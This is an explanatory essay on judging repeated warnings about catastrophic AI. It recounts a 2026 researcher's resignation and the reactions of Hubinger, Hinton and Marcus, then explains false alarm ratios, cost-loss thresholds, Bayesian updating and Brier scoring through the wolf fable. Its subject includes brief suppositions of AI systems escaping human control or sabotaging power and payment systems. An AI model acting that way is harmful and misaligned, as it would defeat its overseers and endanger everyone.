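# Crying wolf about AI: how to judge whether repeated public warnings are credible

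## What does it mean to say that AI warnings cry wolf?

To cry wolf is to warn of a danger that then doesn't appear. Critics accuse people of doing this when those people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, at worst the death of every human being. The gravest warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, which nobody has built yet. The route to it that most worries those giving the warnings is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Alignment is the problem of making such systems act as people intend. In September 2026, a resignation brought the argument over these warnings to a very large public.

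### The episode of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from its data. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that only the last four months were at Anthropic; he spent the rest at its rival OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

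That sentence is easy to misremember. Coxon said that other people in the industry believe AI *could* kill everyone, and he attached no probability to that belief. He did not mean today's systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction". He gave the Wall Street Journal an earlier date, but for a loss of control rather than for deaths, saying that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

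Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and gave the number Coxon had left out. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that this is his own figure, not an official Anthropic estimate. In a follow-up post, embedded in the original English in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026), he called the risk from present models low.

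Within weeks, a columnist in The Irish Times had combined the two statements, pairing Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. The column gave a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. A reader who relied on it would judge Hubinger's forecast wrong some six years too early.

On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He replied that "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He then said, in a remark that got less attention, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. He therefore accepted someone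 else's figure as not unreasonable without vouching for it or any other. In the same interview, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he said that his own time horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps 10 or less.

The best-known rebuttal came a day later from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the scenario Coxon had described to the CNN presenter, in which humanity might be gone in five years. He did not address Hubinger's ten-year figure, but he reproduced Hubinger's post as corroboration that people inside these companies hold the beliefs Coxon ascribed to them. Marcus objected that knowing how to build AI does not make anyone an expert in how the rest of the world works, and that he had never seen anyone from that camp explain with any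 sophistication how a superintelligent machine would get from a motive to killing every human. In a gentler comment quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he said that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but that his account of thinking inside the labs is "disconcerting (and plausible)".

The warnings multiplied through the autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), published before the hearing, reported that the speaker of the New York City Council had asked Coxon to testify on 5 October. In early November Hinton told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl", meaning a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week, might come that year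 or the next (444.hu, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, 2026). On 19 November, as Anthropic made a record stock market debut, Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters and spoke of potentially "highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027" (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). Then Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Renewed calls for a pause followed, which Common Dreams collected. By early December 2026, none of the deadlines in these statements had passed.

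### The boy in the fable was lying

In the fable, a shepherd boy shouts "Wolf!" when he knows there is none, because he enjoys watching the villagers run. They come, find nothing and go home annoyed. When a wolf does arrive, he shouts again, but nobody comes, and the wolf eats the sheep.

The boy in the fable lied, but people now say that someone cried wolf even when the warning was honest and nothing happened. The difference affects how much weight the next warning deserves. The boy shouts for fun, whether or not he has seen anything, so his shout carries no information about wolves. An honest lookout with poor eyesight still shouts more often when something grey is moving at the edge of the wood, so his shout carries some information, and judging his warnings means working out how much.

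The older meaning of crying wolf, deliberately raising a false alarm, survives in AI debates as the suspicion that the warnings are marketing. Some sceptics think that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to make them seem all-powerful. Coxon denied in his thread that the fear was a "marketing stunt". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people it might be one, at least in part. The September evidence leans towards Coxon's view that the fear is sincere. A serving Anthropic employee confirmed the belief under his own name, and Marcus, who thinks that such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, accepts that at least some of them mean it. Sincere warnings can still be wrong, so the dispute shifts from whether the speakers are lying to whether they judge the danger accurately.

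The looser usage also gives people a reason to keep quiet about a danger until they are certain, and by then the harm may have begun. Warnings tend to concern very bad events, which can deserve a warning even while they are unlikely. Someone who warns of a danger with a one-in-ten chance of happening will, nine times in ten, be accused of crying wolf, even if the estimate was exactly right.

### Two accusations under one name

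At a roundtable at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, before the Coxon episode, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed fears of extinction by AI because people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The moderator, the columnist Kevin Roose, raised a different issue, which he called a crying-wolf problem. He said people have started to discount the predictions about AI because new systems keep coming out and the world hasn't ended.

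Guo's remark is an example of the tech-panic charge, which holds that people have always panicked about new technology and that this panic is probably as unfounded as the others. Roose was describing the failed-prediction charge, which holds that AI warners in particular have predicted things that did not happen. Speakers switch between the two charges without noticing, although they require quite different evidence.

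Critics who call AI warnings another tech panic need to establish which earlier technologies caused alarm, who was alarmed, whether those people feared the end of the world or something smaller, such as accidents and nervous illness, and how many of the alarms came true. An essay in Prospect on the September episode draws on literature instead. It argues that the threat from artificial beings is an old tale with roots in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), and that Karel Čapek gave the tale its industrial form in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity. This history may well help explain why Coxon's posts found such a ready audience, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself, because the number of stories about a danger is a poor guide to how great the danger is.

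To show that AI warnings have failed as predictions, critics need a list of who said what would happen, by when, and what happened instead. That list is harder to compile than the critics' confidence suggests, because many famous warnings gave no date. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, for example, gave none. It also called for a precaution, which is different from forecasting that disaster will follow without one.

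Sceptics who say there is no wolf are also making a claim that can turn out to be wrong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander accused Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the extinction scenarios, of having found it implausible at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019 that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Alexander wrote as an angry opponent, so his summary of Pinker's views deserves checking before anyone relies on it.

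Each charge can apply without the other. Someone issuing a first warning has no failed predictions but is still fully open to the tech-panic charge. Even if AI is shown to be unlike the railway, five false predictions of the apocalypse still count against the person who made them. The number of warnings is also weaker evidence than either side suggests. Common Dreams quotes the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asking how many more engineers and scientists need to warn before Congress regulates. She treats the number as a reason to believe the warnings, while a weary critic sees it as a reason to stop listening. Getting much further requires a record of what happened after each warning.

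### Wolves, nights and warnings

Suppose that a lookout guards a village flock for 1,000 nights and that somebody keeps a record. The numbers are invented.

| | Wolf came | No wolf came | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout shouted | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Lookout kept quiet | 1 | 909 | 910 |
| All nights | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that then does not happen, and this lookout gave 81 of them. A false alarm may still have been justified when he gave it, because he saw a grey shape that could have been a wolf. A *miss* is a harmful event that nobody warned of, or one where nobody heeded the warning. The table has one miss, on the night when a wolf came and the lookout kept quiet. If the villagers had slept through one of his nine correct shouts, that would also have been a miss, though the lookout would not have been at fault. The fable ends with this second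 kind of miss, when the villagers ignore a correct warning.

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed. The villagers climbed the hill for nothing after 81 of this man's 90 warnings, so his ratio is 90 per cent, and by the usual standard of public argument he cries wolf.

He is still a good lookout. The *base rate*, meaning how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, is 10 wolves in 1,000 nights, or 1 per cent. A wolf came on 9 of the 90 nights when he shouted, or 10 per cent, and on 1 of the 910 nights when he kept quiet, or about 0.1 per cent. A wolf was therefore about ninety times more likely when he shouted than when he kept quiet, and he warned of nine of the ten wolves.

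By comparison, a man who shouts on 90 nights chosen at random would coincide with a wolf about once and raise 89 false alarms, a ratio of 99 per cent. A lookout with that ratio is useless in this valley. The lookout's 90 per cent is much better, even if the two feel alike to the people he wakes. Another man might shout only when he sees a wolf with a sheep already in its jaws, which happens twice in the 1,000 nights. His false alarm ratio is zero, but he misses the other eight wolves.

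The false alarm ratio also depends on how often wolves come. If the original lookout, with the same eyesight and habits, worked in a valley where wolves come on 100 nights in 1,000, he would catch 90 of them and raise about 74 false alarms. His ratio would fall to 45 per cent even though he had not improved. When a danger is rare, even skilled observers have high false alarm ratios. Whether nine rescued flocks justify 81 wasted climbs depends on how much of a burden each climb is and how much a flock is worth, neither of which the table shows.

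*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If someone is well calibrated, events to which they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Suppose the lookout had always cried "One chance in ten of a wolf!" Wolves came on exactly a tenth of those nights, so he would have been perfectly calibrated, even with a false alarm ratio of 90 per cent. Had he shouted "A wolf, for certain!" on the same nights, the table would look the same but his calibration would be very poor. The wording of a warning therefore matters. Coxon's "could" gives no probability, so nobody can check its calibration. Hubinger's ">10%" is more specific, but calibration can't be tested on a single forecast, and Talking Points Memo objects that people in the labs are putting probabilities on things for which they have no framework at all.

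The figures in the table depend on the choice of those 1,000 nights as the *reference class*, the set of past cases treated as comparable. If all ten wolves came during the 200 nights of winter, the base rate is 5 per cent for a winter night and zero for a summer night, and a villager who quotes 1 per cent in January is using the wrong class. Critics who call AI warnings a tech panic use "new technologies that frightened people" as their class and expect AI to turn out like the rest. Hinton told *Newsnight* that humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself, which amounts to denying that any such class exists. If he is right, neither the critics nor the warners have a base rate to cite, and a figure like 10 per cent can be supported only by argument.

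The table's cell for correct warnings must stay empty when the warnings are about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. Anyone who checks extinction warnings whose dates have passed will therefore find a false-alarm ratio of 100 per cent, however good or bad the forecasters were. Hinton's worldwide power cut and week without payments, by contrast, can be checked, because people will be around at the end of 2027 to record whether either happened.

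## How likely must a danger be before a warning is justified?

The villagers can judge whether the lookout's 81 wasted climbs were worth it by putting a price on a climb and on a wolf attack. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) does this for Aesop's fable at modern prices. A climb costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. An attack costs $600, because the wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. At those prices, the lookout's 90 shouts cost the village $5,400 in lost work and prevented nine attacks that would also have cost $5,400, so the village broke even although nine in ten of his warnings were false.

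### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability of the danger. People who take the precaution pay C whether or not the wolf comes. People who don't take it pay L if the wolf comes and nothing if it stays away, which averages out at p × L. The precaution is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the *cost-loss ratio*. In the fable it is 60/600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. Forecasters have long reasoned this way, and Roulston and Smith cite a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

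A popular version of the argument assumes that a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm. The threshold for a warning is then 1 per cent, and the village can accept as many as 99 false alarms for each real attack, because responding to a hundred alarms is no worse than losing one flock. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, reaches the same figure for someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, so it is worth running whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 per cent. Nesse uses this to explain why healthy bodies produce so much needless panic, pain and coughing.

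He adds that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms, but that is true only if every noise is exactly at the threshold, and some noises are much more likely to be a lion. If a lookout's estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and he shouted at everything above 10 per cent, his false alarm ratio would be 45 per cent, according to a formula in Roulston and Smith. That is half the 90 per cent that the threshold alone suggests. The village should therefore tolerate at most 99 false alarms per attack, and a good lookout will usually raise fewer.

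All these figures assume that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the people who take it pay C and still lose p × (1 − e) × L on average, so the rule becomes

p > C/(e × L)

Suppose an attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm, but the villagers arrive in time to save only half the sheep. The threshold for raising the alarm doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, and the tolerable number of false alarms per attack drops from 99 to 49. If they save only a tenth of the sheep, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and the tolerable number of false alarms falls to nine. This correction could be large for AI; a pause by one company, for instance, might prevent very little if its rivals carried on.

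### A poor lookout or a cautious one?

A lookout may raise many false alarms because he can't tell a wolf from a dog, or because he has decided to shout at anything that might be a wolf. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a faint signal from noise, measures these separately. *Sensitivity* is how well he can tell nights with a wolf from nights without one, and he can't improve it just by deciding to. The *criterion* is how much evidence he requires before he shouts. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on what people fail to notice, explains that observers can adjust their criterion to suit the payoffs.

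Suppose the lookout's eyesight stays the same, but he needs stronger evidence before he shouts. If the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve on wolf nights and another of equal width on ordinary nights, his 1,000 nights turn out roughly as shown below. The total cost is $60 for each climb plus the cost of each attack he missed.

| He shouts at | Wolves caught, of 10 | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Cost if an attack costs $600 | Cost if an attack costs $6,000 |
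|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a faint grey shape | 9 | 81 | 90% | $6,000 | $11,400 |
| a fairly clear shape | 7 | 16 | 70% | $3,180 | $19,380 |
| a very clear shape | 5 | 4 | 44% | $3,540 | $30,540 |
| nothing, ever | 0 | 0 | none | $6,000 | $60,000 |

When an attack costs $600, the lookout who broke even was shouting too readily, because the savings from his clear sightings were covering the losses from his faint ones. When an attack costs $6,000, the same habit is easily the cheapest of the four, although nine in ten of his warnings are still false. The villagers therefore can't judge from a high false alarm ratio alone whether they have hired a poor lookout or a cautious one. They also need to know how many wolves he spotted and how much an attack costs them.

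The best criterion depends on how common the danger is as well as on the stakes, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general formula. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the village, the lookout should shout when the likelihood ratio of what he sees exceeds

(odds against a wolf) × C/(L − C)

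Wolves come on 1 per cent of nights, so the odds against one are 99 to 1. If an attack costs $600, the threshold is 99 × 60/540, or 11, so he should shout only if the shape is at least 11 times as likely to appear when a wolf is there as when one isn't. If an attack costs $6,000, the threshold falls to 1, so he should shout if the shape is even slightly more likely to appear when a wolf is there.

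American tornado warnings show the same trade-off between missed tornadoes and false alarms on a national scale. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that forecasters warned in advance of about 70 per cent of tornadoes in 2011 but only about half from 2013 to 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell, and the change coincided with shorter warnings and an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. This suggests that forecasters had adopted a stricter criterion for issuing warnings. Glahn (2005) reports that in an earlier period, from 1986 to 2003, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 30 per cent to over 75 per cent while the false alarm ratio fell. A change of criterion can't normally improve both, so forecasters had probably become more skilful.

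Glahn also points out that nobody counts the occasions when forecasters rightly gave no warning. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether forecasters changed their criterion for warning or the number of hard-to-judge storms changed. The record of AI warnings has the same gap, since a researcher who examines a new model and sees no reason for alarm seldom makes the news.

The National Weather Service also issues a rarer alert, the tornado emergency, which requires a confirmed tornado. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) puts the false alarm ratio of these alerts at 3 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for all tornado warnings. But the emergencies covered only 23 per cent of tornadoes rated EF-3 or higher on the damage scale, which runs from EF-0 to EF-5. People who waited for an alert that reliable would get none for most severe tornadoes.

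### Why dismissing a catastrophe takes a stronger case

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk should bear a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. He criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that called talk of extinction by AI fearmongering and urged readers to attend to the harm AI does today. Price reasons that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, because overlooking a real catastrophe is far worse than investigating an imaginary one. Criminal courts also divide the burden of proof unequally, placing more of it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms, by contrast, accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one.

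The cost-loss rule makes this argument precise. If a precaution has a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, its supporters need to show that the danger is more than 1 per cent likely, and its opponents that it is less likely than that. Opponents can't just argue that the danger probably won't happen, because that only puts its probability below 50 per cent.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management later said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

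For AI, Price proposes an even stricter standard. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This is the weakest part of his case, because airlines can measure their accident rate over many flights, whereas nobody could show that a new technology has less than a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. Price is more convincing when he argues for a low threshold for taking a risk seriously, because investigating a danger costs little. A low threshold for investigation doesn't make the danger more probable or justify an expensive precaution. Price says he isn't taking a side on whether the danger is real.

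### The boy who cried "5 per cent"

In an online retelling of the fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers run up, find nothing and call him an alarmist, complaining that he told them there was a wolf and there wasn't one. When he repeats the warning the next day, only some of them come. On the third day he hears another suspicious noise and gives the same warning, but everybody stays at home, and this time a wolf comes and eats them all.

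The villagers judged a 5 per cent warning as if the boy had said a wolf was certain. If his figure is exactly right, the chance of no wolf is 90 per cent over two warnings and slightly better than even over 13. On any of those days, the villagers should still come if the climb is less than a twentieth as bad for them as an attack. But the story is a little unfair to them, because the author chose to send the wolf on day three. A boy who knew nothing about wolves could also shout "5 per cent" every day, and two quiet days wouldn't reveal his ignorance.

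Coxon's "could" was treated similarly in September, when Marcus headlined his rebuttal by saying that AI is not going to kill all humans, which reads like a reply to someone who had said it would. Stating a probability gives some protection against this. In a laboratory game, Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that false alarms damaged the credibility of recommendations given without a probability more than that of stated probabilities.

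### Objections to the rule

If a huge loss can make up for a tiny probability, anyone can justify a warning by claiming a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 paper of that name, Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can keep raising the promise until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Someone warning of extinction can likewise raise the claimed loss by counting everyone who might live in the future as well as the eight billion people alive now. Once the claimed loss is a trillion times the cost of the precaution, a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough to justify the precaution, even though nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero.

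Price accepts that this is a reasonable point. He answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the problem hardly arises for AI because the claimed probabilities are nowhere near tiny. Hubinger's figure is more than 10 per cent. If that is roughly right, the deaths of people now alive are enough to justify a great deal of precaution, without any appeal to astronomical numbers. But this reply depends on the figure, and even Hinton doubted that anyone knows how to make a sensible estimate. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a billion will still object to acting on so small a probability. He can fairly answer that at such odds the precaution might just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, so the rule can't be used to decide whether to take it.

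Another objection is that precautions against AI could be very costly. Roulston and Smith note that the cost in the fable is largely the work the villagers would otherwise have done. With AI, the lost work might include developing new medicines, and people would die waiting for them. These losses count towards C and can raise the threshold a lot. Suppose that halting advanced AI research would cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe and would have an even chance of preventing it. The halt would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than 20 per cent likely. Outside inspection of AI models might cost a ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe and have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing it, which gives a threshold of 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a warning is justified depends on what the warner wants people to do about it. A person who puts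 the danger at 10 per cent could consistently support the inspections and oppose the halt.

Waiting can be the better choice if much better evidence is on its way and acting later will be only slightly harder or more expensive. It is a bad choice if the danger may arrive before the evidence does. People who dislike a precaution tend to exaggerate its burden. When the Thiokol engineers advised against launching in the cold, a shuttle manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The *Nature* editorial raised a different concern, that talk of doomsday takes attention away from present harms. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both, though he concedes that time and money are limited.

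The rule also treats the village as one person. Suppose that an attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm for the shepherd, who owns the sheep, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours, who have to climb the hill. If the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent, an alarm is worthwhile for him but not for them. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models the same conflict in animals. In its model, the caller's own payoffs determine when it calls, and the other species that overhear it have different payoffs.

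If the neighbours tire of climbing and stop coming, the shepherd's low threshold no longer protects even his own sheep. In a simple model by Roulston and Smith, people respond more readily when the warner's threshold is higher. For a minor precaution against a large loss, the best threshold rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. They assumed this pattern of response rather than measuring it, so the exact figure means little.

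Their remedy is to state the probability and let people apply their own cost-loss ratios, since anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has to guess other people's ratios. This suits weather forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, notes that their users range from those who act on a small chance to those who wait until the forecast is confident. The remedy suits AI less well, because a law against building superintelligence would bind everyone, including people who would rather take the risk, and would burden some more than others.

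A town that needs a single flood warning for all its residents has the same difficulty. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives an example in which forecasters ask the residents which mistakes would hurt them most. For a flood above 3 metres, the residents consider a miss about as bad as a false alarm, so the town should issue a warning when the probability reaches 50 per cent. Above 4 metres, they consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold drops to 25 per cent. Above 6 metres, they consider it four times as bad, and the threshold drops to 20 per cent. The residents can make these judgements before they know how likely a flood is.

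## How much trust should a warner lose when nothing happens?

The boy who shouted "5 per cent" had lost the whole village after two quiet days. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what those days should have cost him. In its odds form it reads

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the villagers start with even odds between two theories. Either the boy is right, and each of his warnings carries a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, or he knows nothing, and the chance is 1 per cent, the same as on any other day. A quiet day after a warning is 95 per cent likely if he is right and 99 per cent likely if he knows nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After two warnings with no wolf, the villagers should multiply the odds by that ratio twice, so their belief in him should fall only from 50 per cent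 to about 48.

### Three quiet steps

Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, applies the same reasoning to the war in Ukraine. Ukraine received HIMARS rocket launchers, then ATACMS missiles, then F-16 jets. Each time, some people feared Vladimir Putin would respond with a nuclear weapon or a wider war, but he didn't. Commentators concluded that the worriers had been wrong and that the US could safely escalate further.

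Alexander compares the theory that each new weapon brings a 2 per cent chance of Putin using a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that the chance is zero. The probability that three new weapons lead to no nuclear strike is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941 on the first theory and 1 on the second. A sensible observer who started with even odds would therefore move to 0.941 to 1, or 48.5 per cent against 51.5. The three apparent refutations lower the observer's confidence in the first theory by only 1.5 percentage points.

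A warner who gave a 90 per cent chance each time should lose far more trust. If his estimates were right, the probability that nothing would happen at any of the three steps was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster he gave at each step | Probability of three quiet steps if he was right | Belief in him afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.941 | 48.5% |
| 10% | 0.729 | 42.2% |
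| 50% | 0.125 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

All four warners have a false alarm ratio of 100 per cent, but the 2 per cent warner would need 342 quiet steps to lose as much trust as the 90 per cent warner lost in three.

Hubinger's figure is near the mild end. If it means exactly 10 per cent over ten years, and humanity is still here in September 2036, an observer who began at even odds between his figure and no risk at all should then give his figure a 47 per cent chance of being right. That is a drop of less than three percentage points, though many people will feel that the decade has settled the matter.

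A failed warning should also lower a listener's estimate of the risk by no more than the warning had raised it. Alexander invents Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Her listener privately puts the chance at 0.00001 per cent, and Penny puts it at 90 per cent. He thinks they are equally likely to be right, so he settles on 45 per cent. After three Republican terms with elections intact, his estimate should drop to 0.09 per cent, which is the remaining 0.1 per cent chance that Penny's estimate is right multiplied by her 90 per cent. That is close to where he was before he met her. If he had started with good evidence of a larger risk, he should go back to that larger estimate. Likewise, a pundit's wrong prediction that Fidel Castro would die in a given year was no reason to think Castro immortal, and people should have returned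 to the actuarial table.

Alexander admits he got this wrong himself. People said in 2020 and again in 2022 that President Biden had dementia, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them when they said it in 2024. He now thinks he should have started from the risk of dementia for a man of Biden's age, which he puts at about 4 per cent a year. After two years in which he hadn't paid attention, there was about an 8 per cent chance that Biden had developed it, however partisan some of the people raising the alarm were.

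### Does the danger grow?

In Alexander's main example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose. If it isn't, he is sure that the fatal dose is below 2,000 mg, and he thinks every dose in that range is equally likely to be the fatal one.

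| Next dose | Doctor's belief that a fatal dose exists | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 2.5% |
| 250 mg | 48.7% | 3.8% |
| 500 mg | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 mg | 42.9% | 14.3% |

Each safe dose makes the doctor a little less sure that the drug is dangerous, even though each new dose is riskier than the one before. The patient was right to trust the doctor somewhat less after three false alarms, but wrong to infer that he could double the dose.

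Penny's warnings lack this feature, in Alexander's view, because nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. When the chance is constant, a term without a dictatorship is mildly good news about the next one. Critics of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing of the largest AI models, complained that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and that the first two sizes had proved harmless. Alexander compares these increases to further doses of the drug. He would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so the dispute is about when it will become able to, and each new size is worth checking.

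A sceptic will say that this assumes what is in dispute. The doctor knows from other drugs that some dose is toxic, and insurers have watched millions of people grow old, but there are no past superintelligences to learn from. Alexander's wording also groups together AI that is powerful, AI that helps terrorists and AI that kills everyone, and someone could expect the milder ones by 2500 and still reject extinction. Defences might improve as fast as the systems do, in which case each harmless generation would help people prepare for the next. And almost any alarm can be described as a growing danger. Penny could say that every term weakens the institutions a bit more. Alexander keeps her off the list because of a judgement about American politics, which can't be derived from Bayes' rule.

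A constant chance is a poor model of AI, because the quiet record so far comes from weaker systems than the ones the gravest warnings are about. The harmlessness of the last few models therefore doesn't show that the next will be harmless. But the sceptic is still partly right, because the result depends on the starting odds. The doctor's table began with even odds that a fatal dose exists, and three safe doses only brought that down to 43 per cent. A doctor who began at one in a thousand would put the chance of death from the 1,000 mg dose at about one in 4,000. The disagreement over AI is largely about that starting figure, which neither side can get from counting quiet years.

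### Keeping score

Forecasters who give probabilities and dates are usually graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

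Suppose the village lookout now makes dated claims.

| Claim | His probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf tracks in the upper valley by 1 November | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A sheep goes missing by 1 December | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Someone sees a wolf from the village by 1 December | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A wolf attacks the flock by New Year | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| A wolf attacks a sheepdog by New Year | 10% | No | 0.01 |

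His score is 0.31/5, or 0.062. Four of his five warnings came to nothing, and a critic could make him sound ridiculous by listing them. A neighbour who gave every claim a zero chance would score 0.20, because the claim about the tracks came true. An alarmist who gave every claim a 90 per cent chance would score 0.65.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the lookout believes the chance is 10 per cent and writes down 10, his expected score is 0.09. Rounding down to zero to avoid looking foolish worsens it to 0.10, and writing 50 per cent to get people's attention worsens it to 0.25.

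For rare dangers, though, it takes many forecasts for the score to separate good judges from lazy ones. Over the 1,000 nights on which ten wolves came, a lookout who said 10 per cent on his 90 suspicious nights and 0.1 per cent on the others would score 0.0091. A man who stayed in bed and always said zero would score 0.0100. The lookout picked out nine of the ten wolves, yet the scores differ by only 0.0009. Overconfidence is much easier to catch. Someone who said "a wolf, for certain" on the same 90 nights and zero on the rest would score 0.082. A handful of forecasts about catastrophe can therefore expose someone who exaggerates, but it can't establish that a person who keeps saying "no" knows anything.

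### Warnings that nobody can score

Coxon's "could" is compatible with 2 per cent and with 90, and the first table shows how differently those two warners should fare.

A warning with no date is even harder to test. If someone says only that AI will destroy humanity one day, a year without disaster is equally likely whether he is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so however many such years pass, they give listeners no reason to trust him more or less. They have to judge the warning purely on its argument.

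Some warners give dates and then move them. A warner might, for example, give an even chance of catastrophe within five years, then repeat the forecast each time five years pass without one. Each forecast sounds moderate, but if all four were right, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be only one in 16. A listener who began at even odds that the warner was right should now put the probability at about 6 per cent. The warner avoids this loss of trust only if people judge the latest forecast and forget the other three.

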